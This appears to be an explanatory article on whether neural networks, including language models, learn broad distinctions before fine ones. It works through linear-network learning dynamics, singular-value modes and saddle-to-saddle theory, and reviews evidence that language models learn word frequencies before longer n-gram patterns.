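# Do modern neural networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

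## What would it mean for a network to learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

Progressive differentiation is a pattern of learning in which items are first split into broad groups, and those groups are later split into narrower ones. Psychologists described it in young children, and researchers then found it in small artificial neural networks. The standard example is a network that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd introduced in 1993 to learn simple facts about eight living things: canary, robin, salmon, sunfish, oak, pine, rose and daisy. Given "canary" and "can", for instance, it had to answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". In later simulations, this kind of network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018)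 took these simulations as its starting point.

In their long study of the network, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described "waves of differentiation". They attributed the waves to properties that tend to occur together across items, such as having feathers, having wings and flying. Recent work on language models still cites the idea, for example *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). But a language model learns from raw text, not from a list of species and their properties. Whether it follows the same order depends on what "broad" means for a language model, and researchers use the word, or near-synonyms such as "simple" and "coarse", for at least four different things.

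### Some terms

A neural network turns an input into an output by repeated arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the output with the right answer and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and most evidence about the order of learning comes from running the same test on successive checkpoints.

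Between input and output, the network computes lists of numbers that form its internal representation of the input. Two items have similar representations when their lists are close together. A network "separates plants from animals" when the lists for oak and rose have moved away from those for canary and salmon.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that follows had a low probability. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, turned Rumelhart and Todd's facts into a next-token prediction task with 92 three-word sentences such as "robin can fly". Since "robin can" has three valid endings (grow, move, fly), a perfect model gives each a probability of one third,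 and even its loss stays above zero.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous n−1 tokens in its training text. In the corpus above, a unigram model captures only that "grow" is a common word. A bigram model captures that "grow" often follows "can". Capturing that robins fly and oaks do not requires a trigram model, which uses two words of context.

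The remaining tool is singular value decomposition, which works on a table. Saxe and colleagues explain it with four living things and their properties:

| | grow | move | roots | fly | swim | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition splits this table into ranked patterns called modes. A mode pairs a score for every item with a score for every property, and its singular value measures how strong the pattern is. The strongest mode describes the average living thing. The next one gives positive scores to canary, salmon and "move" and negative scores to oak, rose and "roots", so it separates animals from plants. The last two modes separate canary from salmon and oak from rose.

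The singular values for this table are about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, the number of filled cells, so the animal–plant mode accounts for a quarter of that total and the bird–fish mode for a twelfth. The broad distinction is stronger because it involves all four items, while the bird–fish distinction involves only two.

### Four scales from coarse to fine

Class-hierarchy order is the order in which a network learns the levels of a taxonomy, such as animal, then bird, then robin. This sense is the closest to the original finding. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports on a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that learned an artificial grammar with three nested levels of word category. The researchers saved the model every 1,000 steps for 150,000 steps. The widest categories were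 in place by step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the narrowest by 134,000. The paper presents these figures with animated charts that reduce the word representations to two dimensions, which is a rough way to examine them.

Researchers usually measure the distance between groups in the network's internal representation. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) averaged the squared distance between the representations of two images, one from each of two classes, over all such pairs. That average equals the squared distance between the two class averages plus the spread inside each class. A network has learned a distinction when the group averages are far apart relative to the spread within the groups.

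In their experiment, they merged ten image classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained on only the merged labels. The representations grouped by the original ten classes before they settled into the five pairs. Whether a distinction is broad depends on whether the inputs on each side of it resemble one another, not on how few classes the labels define.

**Order of statistics.** Here a distinction is coarse if it depends on only a few parts of the input considered together. For images, the lowest-order statistic of a class is the average value of each pixel, the next is how pairs of pixels vary together, and then come patterns among three or more. For text, the lowest-order statistic is how often each token occurs, followed by how often each pair occurs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that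 these two sequences are equivalent. If each token is written as a row of 0s with a single 1, the n-gram frequencies of the text are exactly the averages and higher-order correlations of those numbers. The tendency to learn lower-order statistics first is called the distributional simplicity bias, and "statistical order" here means the resulting sequence.

Jones and McClelland's tiny transformer gives an example. In a fast early phase, its predictions depended almost entirely on the word just before the blank, so it predicted "grow" after "can" whatever the species. The species started to affect its predictions only in a slower second phase.

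One way to measure statistical order is to compare a model's predictions with those of a limited predictor. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses it to compare a transformer with predictors that have access to 4, 8 and 12 positions of context, and the transformer came close to each of them in that order. Belrose and colleagues also test models on altered data. They generate fake text from a unigram or bigram model and track a language model's loss on it across checkpoints. For images, they alter the low-order statistics of one class to match those of another, then check whether the network changes its answer. Tests on altered data are more informative because two predictors can agree on ordinary text for different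 reasons.

**Frequency of the function.** The function a network computes may vary slowly or rapidly as the input changes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines spectral bias as the tendency to fit the slowly varying, low-frequency components earlier in training. For example, a network can store a photograph by learning to return the colour at any given position. Smooth areas of sky are low-frequency and the edge of a roof is high-frequency, so a network with this bias produces a blurred picture before a sharp one.

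To measure the effect, researchers use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. They apply it to the network's output at each checkpoint and compare the height of each wave with its height in the target. "Frequency" here means the frequency of a wave, not how often a word occurs. Spectral bias is also different from simplicity bias, the broader preference for simple functions, though *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* treats them as related.

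**Number of units.** A solution can also be coarse in the sense that a network with few units could express it. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) define simplicity this way in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). In the common ReLU network, for example, each neuron can add one bend to the function. The loss plateaus while the network does the best it can with one bend, then drops quickly as it acquires a second. Zhang and colleagues call this stepwise pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

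The relevant count is the number of effective units, which can be smaller than the number of neurons with non-zero weights because neurons whose weights are proportional to one another act as one unit. In a linear network, which has no nonlinear activation functions, this count is the rank of the product of its weight matrices, meaning the number of modes the network has learned.

That last fact explains why the older literature could use one word for both senses. On the table of four living things, each extra unit lets a linear network learn one more mode, and the modes are ranked from broad to narrow. Ordering the distinctions by taxonomy therefore gives the same result as ordering them by the number of units they require, but the two orders need not match on other data.

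### Where the scales disagree

Spelling shows that a distinction can be both simple and fine. Word endings are cues to grammatical class. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) estimates that about 12% of words in American English contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. When an ending is its own token, it is also one of the simplest statistics in a text, because a model can detect it without looking at anything else. But the words that share an ending such as "-ists" are only a small group of nouns.

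Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a difference between the two scales in a language model. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with many public checkpoints, and extracted features, which are directions in its internal representation that respond to a recognisable kind of text. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and how that contribution was divided among three checkpoints, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

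| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This looks like coarse before fine if "coarse" means statistically simpler, since detecting one token is easier than recognising a class of words that look nothing alike. But in terms of categories the order is fine before coarse, because "-ists" is a narrower group than plural nouns for people, and the network learned it first. Bayazit and colleagues describe the change as one from specific tokens to abstract grammar.

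The evidence against class-hierarchy order is weak, however. The shares concern one grammatical task, so a preposition detector may have existed earlier without helping with verbs. The researchers also labelled the features by hand, a method they acknowledge is partly subjective. Still, two people could report opposite findings from this table about whether the model learned "broad things first", and both would be using the phrase correctly.

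Words form a taxonomy whose distinctions can be ranked by strength. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses singular values to rank the concepts that distinguish words and contexts, and finds that combining more of these concepts gives narrower groups. It hypothesizes that a model learns to separate verbs from non-verbs before it learns tense and aspect. So a language model could learn broad grammatical categories before fine ones, but develop detectors for word endings before both.

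### When a distinction counts as learned

Networks usually learn gradually, so a claim about the order in which they learn things needs a rule for when each one counts as learned. Here, a network has learned something once its score is halfway between its starting and final levels. A is learned earlier than B if the score on A reaches its halfway point sooner.

Chang and Bergen (2021) used this rule in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, borrowing it from research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it. They tracked 611 words at about 200 points in training. For each word they measured surprisal, which is high when the model gives the word a low probability, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the values. The halfway mark lay between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

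The skill that starts to rise first may not be the first to get halfway. Suppose one skill leaves chance level at step 100 and gets halfway at step 10,000, while another leaves chance at step 1,000 and gets halfway at step 2,000. Under the halfway rule, the second skill is learned earlier, though the first began earlier. The two criteria nearly coincide when each rise is brief compared with the wait before it. Saxe and colleagues show that rises are this brief in linear networks with two layers of weights when the starting weights are very small, but one has to check whether the same holds in large models.

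Progress should also be measured relative to each curve's own final value. In a linear network with one layer of weights, every mode approaches its final strength along the same exponential curve, so all modes get halfway at the same time. A strong mode still passes any fixed threshold before a weak one because its final value is higher. A researcher who used a fixed threshold would report that the network learned the broad distinction first when it learned all of them at once. With a second layer, the strong mode does reach its halfway point sooner.

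The rule has weaknesses. Because the reference is the model's own best result, a word that the model never learns well can still count as learned early. The choice of one half is a convention, which is why *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) averages the time over ten cut-offs from 50% to 95%. The same paper found a single S-curve unreliable for its data and fitted a double one. When a curve rises twice, the halfway point can fall in either rise. Belrose and colleagues found that the loss on unigram text falls early in training and then rises again, so the final value would be a poor reference. Chang and Bergen avoid this problem by using the best value reached at any point in training.

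## Why would gradient descent pick up the broad distinctions first?

Gradient descent moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Nothing in that rule favours general categories, so an explanation has to show why following it usually leads to the broad distinctions first. The most complete explanation comes from Saxe and colleagues, who analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. They derived when the network learns each mode of its training data, which depends mainly on the mode's singular value.

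### A formula for the learning time

The network has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. Each input unit stands for one item, such as a canary, and each output unit for one property, such as flying. A weight matrix, W1, connects the inputs to the hidden layer, and a second, W2, connects the hidden layer to the outputs. The units are linear, so the output for an input x is W2·W1·x. The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so a network with a single weight matrix could compute the same functions, but the course of learning would be very different.

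Training lowers the squared difference between the network's output and the correct properties. If the learning rate is small, training covers every item many times before the weights change much, so the changes depend only on averages over the whole data set. The relevant average here is the correlation between items and properties. When every item has its own input unit, this correlation is the item–property table multiplied by a constant that only rescales time.

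Saxe and colleagues split this table into its modes. If the weights start small, the modes barely interfere with one another, so we can follow each one separately. For a mode with singular value s, the first weight matrix carries it with some strength c and the second with some strength d, so the whole network expresses it with strength a = c·d. Training has to bring a up to s. Gradient descent changes c at a rate proportional to d·(s − a), and d at a rate proportional to c·(s − a), so each layer's progress depends on the other. While d is close to zero, for example, increasing c barely reduces the loss, and the gradient for c stays close to zero.

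With small starting weights c and d are roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here t counts passes through the data and τ is a time constant that doubles when the learning rate halves. The term (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a in front means that growth feeds on itself. A mode near zero grows slowly, then exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and levels off when little error remains. If it starts at a small strength a0, its path is an S-shaped curve:

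a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

The halfway point follows directly. For a(t) to equal s/2, the denominator must be twice e^(2st/τ), which means that e^(2st/τ) = s/a0 − 1. Taking logarithms gives

t½ = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a0 − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the factor 1/s dominates, and a mode with twice the singular value gets halfway in roughly half the time.

Without the hidden layer, the strength b of a mode follows τ · db/dt = s − b, so its growth rate is no longer multiplied by its current strength. Every mode that starts from zero then follows the shared exponential curve described earlier and gets halfway at τ·ln 2, or about 0.69τ. Saxe and colleagues use a stricter criterion, the time a mode needs to come within a small distance ε of its final strength. That time is about τ·ln(s/ε) without a hidden layer and about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε) with one. Without a hidden layer, the singular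 value therefore has only a slight effect, through the logarithm.

### Four living things, worked through

The singular values of the table of canary, salmon, oak and rose come from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, and it shares two with the salmon and one each with the oak and the rose. The singular value of the animal–plant mode is the square root of the canary's overlap with the animals, including itself, minus its overlap with the plants, which is √(3 + 2 − 1 − 1) = √3. For the mode that covers what all four share, the overlaps are all added, which gives √(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = √7. For the mode that separates the canary from the salmon, the singular value is √(3 − 2) = 1.

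With a starting strength of a0 = 0.001, the halfway times are:

| Mode | Singular value | With a hidden layer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ | 0.69τ |
| animal or plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.69τ |
| canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

When the network is halfway through learning the animal–plant mode, it has learned 97% of what all four items share and only 7% of the distinctions between single items. This is a simple example of progressive differentiation. The order comes entirely from the sizes of the singular values.

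The stages are more distinct when the starting weights are smaller. A mode with singular value 1 takes about 2.2τ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength, however small a0 is, but the climb starts later as a0 gets smaller. At a0 = 0.000001, the three modes reach half their final strength at 2.8τ, 4.1τ and 6.9τ. At a0 = 0.001, their climbs overlap considerably.

Learning in stages also produces temporary errors. "Fly" belongs only to the canary, so the salmon's score for flying should end at zero. The mode for what all four items share raises that score by 0.25, because one item in four flies. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because one animal in two flies. The canary–salmon mode then subtracts 0.5. Because this mode is learned last, the salmon's score rises temporarily, peaking at about 0.38 near 2.6τ. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe things that nobody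 has taught them, such as that worms have bones. Without a hidden layer, the three contributions grow in step and always cancel, so the error never appears.

### Strongest first, which is not always broadest first

To find out whether a hierarchy generally ranks the modes from broad to narrow, and not just for four hand-picked items, Saxe and colleagues generated data by imitating evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree with the value +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping on each. The items are the tips of the tree, and two items are more alike if their last common ancestor is more recent. In such data, the modes match the splits in the tree, and the singular values shrink with each level down. When each node has many branches, the time needed to learn a level is proportional to the square root of the number of nodes on it, divided by the square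 root of the jump in similarity there. If every node has nine branches and the jumps are equal, each level takes about three times as long as the one above.

This result assumes that every property follows the same tree, but many real properties do not. Saxe and colleagues give the example of being male or female, which links animals and plants that are far apart in the taxonomy. We can add four columns to the table, two for properties that only the canary and rose have and two for properties that only the salmon and oak have. The canary now has five properties in common with itself, three with the rose, two with the salmon and one with the oak. The split between canary and rose on one side and salmon and oak on the other has a strength of 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 5, while the animal–plant split still has a strength of 5 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 3.

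| Mode | Singular value | Halfway time |
|---|---|---|
| what all four share | √11 ≈ 3.32 | 1.22τ |
| canary and rose or salmon and oak | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.72τ |
| animal or plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| what remains | 1 | 3.45τ |

The network now learns the cross-cutting split before it separates animals from plants. Both splits divide the four items into two pairs, so neither is broader, and the network first learns the one that more properties follow. With only one added property per pair, the two splits would tie at √3.

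Saxe and colleagues give a milder version, in which canary and rose share a single extra property, such as bright colour. Animal versus plant still comes first, but the two finest modes change. One now separates bright items from dull ones, and the other groups canary with oak and salmon with rose. The salmon's row in the table hasn't changed, but its groupings have, because each mode depends on all the items.

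A narrow category can also be strong if its members have enough in common. Saxe and colleagues hid a category in a large, noisy table of items and properties and found that the network learns it only if a quantity they call coherence is above 1. Coherence is the number of items in the category times the number of properties they share, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the table. This is then multiplied by a measure of how much more often those properties occur inside the category than outside. Twenty items that share 80 properties therefore count for as much as 80 items that share 20. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties can have a coherence of about 1.26, just enough for the network to find it.

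People are a well-known exception to the broad-first order. They name things most readily at a middle level, "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", and in some experiments with artificial categories they learn that level first. Psychologists call this the basic-level advantage. The theory reproduces it provided that items in neighbouring categories have opposite properties, and therefore negative similarity. In an example with two species each of bird, fish, tree and flower, and properties coded as +1 or −1, the two species of bird might have a similarity of 0.6, and any animal and any plant a similarity of zero.

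| Similarity of birds to fish (and of trees to flowers) | Strength of animal–plant split | Strength of bird–fish split |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The numbers are squared singular values, up to a common factor. In the second row, the network learns bird versus fish before animal versus plant. In a regular tree, such a reversal happens only if birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants, which is a demanding condition. Saxe and colleagues note that the human effect may have other causes. Experimenters usually find it in naming tasks with older children and adults, whereas the evidence for broad-first learning comes from infants who do not yet speak. Some names are also more common than others.

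### Before any distinction, the average answer

In the table of four living things, the strongest mode does not distinguish between the items. A network that has learned only this mode gives the same output for every item, the average of each column: 1 for "grow", 0.5 for "move" and "roots", and 0.25 for each property that only one item has. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies this stage and argues that it is very common. The "optimal constant solution" is the single answer that gives the lowest loss for a learner that ignores the input. For squared error, it is the average target. For a language model trained on next-token prediction, it is the frequency of each token.

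The separate first stage depends on the network as well as the table of properties. Removing "grow" from the table, so that no property belongs to all four items, lowers the constant mode from √7 to √3. It then ties with animal versus plant, and the separate first stage disappears. But most networks have bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to the input of each unit. A bias term works like an extra input that is on for every item, so it strengthens whatever the items have in common.

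To calculate the effect, Rubruck and colleagues use a version of the growth equation that covers inputs that resemble one another. If d measures how strongly the inputs vary along a mode, the mode's curve levels off at s/d instead of s, but s still sets its speed. In the four-item table, an always-on input raises the constant mode's singular value from √7 to √35, or about 5.92. At a0 = 0.001, this cuts the constant mode's halfway time from 1.49τ to about 0.60τ and leaves the other modes' times unchanged. Rubruck and colleagues proved that the constant mode comes first whenever it is a mode of both the input similarities and the output similarities, and all of these similarities are positive.

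Ordinary images produce the same effect without bias terms, because they resemble one another. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on eight classes of handwritten digits with a hierarchy of labels. Networks without bias terms still moved towards the average answer early in training. When the researchers copied each class into its own part of a larger image, so that no two classes shared pixels, this early stage disappeared. They also found that a single, almost constant pattern dominates the similarities between images in three common image collections.

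They also gave the task to people. Ten participants learned over three days which three plants belonged to each of eight planets, without being told that the plants formed a hierarchy. The score for each plant was how often a learner correctly left it out. At the start of training, this score dropped for the plants at the top of the hierarchy, which belong to the most planets, both in people and in networks with bias terms. A learner who relies on overall frequency would show this drop, because they would pick the common plants even when those were wrong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. The comparison is qualitative, and it cannot show whether people have something like a bias term or are responding to similarities between the pictures.

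In the modified equation, a mode's singular value s equals its final strength multiplied by d, so s is large when the inputs vary a lot along that mode, even if the distinction matters little for the answer. Correlated inputs also make networks without a hidden layer learn modes in order, because each mode approaches its final strength at a rate set by d. What a network learns early from images therefore depends partly on what is visually prominent. The equation is exact only when the inputs and outputs have matching modes, which is at best approximately true of natural data.

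### How much the assumptions matter

The original solution requires small starting weights that are about equally strong in both layers, uncorrelated inputs, and a learning rate well below 1 divided by the product of the largest singular value and the number of items. Saxe and colleagues also assumed that the modes are separate at the start, which is only approximately true of random weights. Networks with large starting weights, or with knowledge from earlier training, can follow quite different paths.

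*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) removes the last of these assumptions for networks in which one weight matrix starts at zero and the other starts small and random. It still assumes uncorrelated inputs. In the first phase of training, the network's internal directions turn towards the modes of the data, while its output stays near zero and the loss does not change. In the second phase, the network learns the singular values from largest to smallest. This phase takes longer when the starting weights are smaller. If the non-zero matrix starts with all its singular values equal to √(2ρ), then by time c·ln(1/ρ) the network has recovered every singular value of the data above 1/(2c). This agrees with the halfway formula when a0 is very small.

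With a handful of modes, the loss falls in steps. Their analysis covers networks with very many modes, where the steps merge into a continuous decline, although the network still learns the strongest modes first. A smooth loss curve, which large models often have, is therefore compatible with a strict order of learning.

The order also seems to hold in deeper networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) simulates a six-layer linear network under different variants of gradient descent, and sharp changes coincide with increases in rank. None of this work covers the nonlinear units that practical networks depend on. Jones and McClelland have since applied the linear theory to a small transformer, but the theory does not guarantee that its results hold there.

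### From modes to neurons, kernels and heads

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain stepwise learning without relying on linearity. They start from the fact that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best possible solution, so its gradient is zero. If we copy that neuron and give each copy half of the original output weight, the resulting two-neuron network has the same outputs, and its gradient is still zero. Under mild conditions, this solution is a saddle of the two-neuron network, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

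Zhang and colleagues proved this for any layer made up of interchangeable units, whether they are neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. During training, their simulated networks passed through related versions in which the spare units were near zero or had weights that were combinations of other units' weights.

Their second proof concerns the paths between these flat points. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero, provided its output is zero. A network in either state behaves like a narrower one until something disturbs it. If a small disturbance frees only one unit, training leads from the best solution with one effective unit to the best solution with two, and the loss levels off and then drops. Whether ordinary training follows such a path depends on whether one unit, or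 one direction, grows much faster than the rest.

This can happen in two ways. In linear networks, the data cause it. Every neuron's weights grow fastest along the strongest mode, so all the neurons line up with it and together act as one unit. Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights start at size ε, then by the time the strongest mode has grown to ordinary size, the next has reached only about ε^(1 − s2/s1), where s1 and s2 are the strengths of the two modes. For the first two modes of the four-item table and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.09.

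In attention models, the order of learning depends on the starting weights. The weights grow faster than exponentially, and the simplest version of the equation is dv/dt = v². Suppose that one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.002, whereas with exponential growth it would have reached 0.5. One head therefore becomes large while the others are still near zero, and it is usually the head with the largest starting weights.

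The second mechanism weakens the link between stages and broad distinctions. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave every mode the same singular value. The linear network learned all the modes at once, after a single plateau at the start. The attention model still learned in steps, although its plateaus were shorter. Plateaus in an attention model's loss are therefore poor evidence that it is learning distinctions from strong to weak. Adding heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting weights are then closer together. Widening the linear network had little effect.

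The support for these claims varies by architecture:

| Architecture | What each stage adds | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| linear network | one rank, that is, one mode | analysis of two-layer networks, plus simulation |
| ReLU network | one kink | proofs about flat points and paths, training simulated |
| convolutional network | one kernel | analysis of the linear version, ReLU version simulated |
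| self-attention | one head | analysis of a simplified linear version, plus simulation |

The theory is incomplete even for the cases that have been analysed. The theorems about growth describe simplified equations that hold near the starting point, and the argument that the same process repeats at each later saddle is heuristic. For networks with more layers, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They also identify exceptions. Networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped function) begin like linear networks but probably do not go on to visit saddles in general. Networks with large, fully random starting weights generally skip the stages, although large weights with a simple, low-rank structure still produce them.

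The evidence for transformers is thinner. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model that starts from small weights. In the first stage of training, its outer weight matrices take on a rank-one structure while the weights that determine where the model attends barely change, so the model learns something simple before it begins to select among earlier words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. It also describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed the same behaviour and their combined effect produced a sudden improvement. The loss can therefore drop sharply even if no single unit switches on abruptly.

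## Do language models learn word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer patterns?

Linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. A transformer trained on raw text might not do the same, so researchers have tested this by comparing a language model's predictions at each checkpoint with those of n-gram models. The predictions consistently come to resemble word frequencies first, then word-pair frequencies, then the frequencies of longer runs of words.

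### One sentence, three predictions

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates n-gram prediction with the unfinished sentence "London is the biggest city in". A person might continue with "England" or "the UK". For the n-gram models, suppose that a training text of one billion words has these (invented) counts:

| Model | Context it uses | Count of the context | Then "the" | Then "England" | Probability of "England" |
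|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unigram | none | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.005% |
| bigram | "in" | 20,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 5-gram | "the biggest city in" | 400 | 120 | 4 | 1% |

All three models rank "the" first, with probabilities of 5%, 25% and 30%, but they would generate very different text. The unigram model has the same probabilities at every position, so its most likely continuation is "the the the". The bigram model produces plausible word pairs that do not form a sentence. The 5-gram model produces fluent phrases, but "London" is outside its window, so it would make the same prediction for "Chicago is the biggest city in".

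Long runs are also rare. Most five-word runs in a new sentence never occur in the training text, which is why *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the practical limit at n = 4 or 5. A common remedy is to back off to a shorter run. If "the biggest city in Lancashire" never occurs, the model drops the first word and looks up "biggest city in Lancashire". One such scheme, Stupid Backoff, multiplies the shorter run's estimate by 0.4 as a penalty. A 5-gram model's prediction is therefore often actually a bigram or unigram prediction.

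### Early evidence from small models

Karpathy and colleagues reported n-gram-like stages in recurrent networks in 2016. Chang and Bergen later found them in four models while studying how models learn words. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The other two were transformers, one of the GPT-2 type, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

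At the start, each model gave every token about the same probability. Its predictions then moved towards the tokens' frequencies, even when this made them worse. "Lollipop" is so rare that its frequency is lower than the probability it would get if all tokens were equally likely. So the LSTM's predictions of "lollipop" got worse before they improved, which would be odd if the network were simply getting better at each word.

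Chang and Bergen then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and those of a unigram and a bigram model. All four models approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. They kept approaching the bigram distribution for a while longer before moving away from that too. Any good language model resembles an n-gram model to some extent, because both reflect the same language. But these models were closer to the unigram and bigram distributions partway through training than at the end, so they must have relied too heavily on the frequencies of words and word pairs for a time, which Chang and Bergen call temporary overfitting. Nothing in the design of the two transformers favours neighbouring words, because they learn what each position means from a random start.

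Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested models on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, such as "The groups buy" and "The groups dislike". A model's score on a set is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers then correlated the 67 scores across models and checkpoints.

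Four small GPT-2 models with different random starting weights had almost the same profile from about step 10,000 onwards. A larger GPT-2 model's profile had a correlation above 0.9 with theirs when the models were compared at equal performance. Changing the training text altered the profile more than changing the starting weights did, but this effect shrank as training went on.

A unigram model, which scores sentences only by how common their words are, got seven of the 67 sets of grammar tests entirely right and eight entirely wrong. It tends to do well when the error involves a rarer word and badly when the error involves a more common one. On three of the sets that the unigram model failed, a small GPT-2 model also started at 0%, where guessing would score 50%, and improved later. We would expect this if the GPT-2 model began by favouring common words.

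The network seems to learn which words occur near each other before it learns their exact order, so it does not simply progress from shorter n-grams to longer ones. Choshen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that averages over the preceding words and ignores their order. Early in training, the normal model resembled this "bag of words" model more than it resembled any n-gram model. Later, n-gram models, which use word order, became the better match.

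### From unigrams to 5-grams

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text, shuffled differently each time, and saved 222 checkpoints of each. They also had the models continue short prompts:

| Step | Training tokens | Continuation of "This is" |
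|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | random words, including "liqueur" and "Jakarta" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | a row of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's" and more of the same |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life" |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | a full sentence about a house for sale in North Vancouver |

At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". The researchers sampled at a low "temperature", which exaggerates this repetition by making likely tokens even likelier.

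For a more exact comparison, they recorded each model's surprisal on a million tokens of unseen text and correlated it with the surprisal of n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by the correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order. The stages overlap, since the models were already producing stock phrases when they most resembled a unigram model.

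Word frequency alone also explained 76% of the variation in when a model learned a given token, and adding the 5-gram probability barely improved the fit. The 5-gram probability was more useful for explaining which tokens the models predicted well for a time and then got worse at. This happened more often with tokens that are improbable after the preceding four. Chang and colleagues therefore describe training as learning n-grams early and then gradually refining the rarer ones.

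In their data, the halfway rule can also assign learning times that are too early to badly learned tokens. Of 122 tokens with very low 5-gram probabilities and very early learning times, 89% had their best score in the first 1,000 steps, after which their scores became substantially worse.

### Word counts as averages

A small case shows why Belrose and colleagues could treat n-gram frequencies as averages and correlations, which statisticians call moments.

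Suppose a language has only two words, "apple" and "pear". We can write "apple" as (1, 0) and "pear" as (0, 1), so "apple apple pear" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The average of the first number over many three-word texts is the share of texts that begin with "apple". The product of the second and fifth numbers is 1 when the text begins with "pear" and has "apple" in third place, and is 0 otherwise, so its average is the frequency of that combination. Averages of single numbers correspond to word frequencies, averages of products of two numbers correspond to pair frequencies, and so on.

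This definition includes pairs of words at any distance, so it could cover the bag-of-words stage that Choshen and colleagues observed. However, Belrose and colleagues left non-adjacent pairs out of their experiments because counting them takes too much memory.

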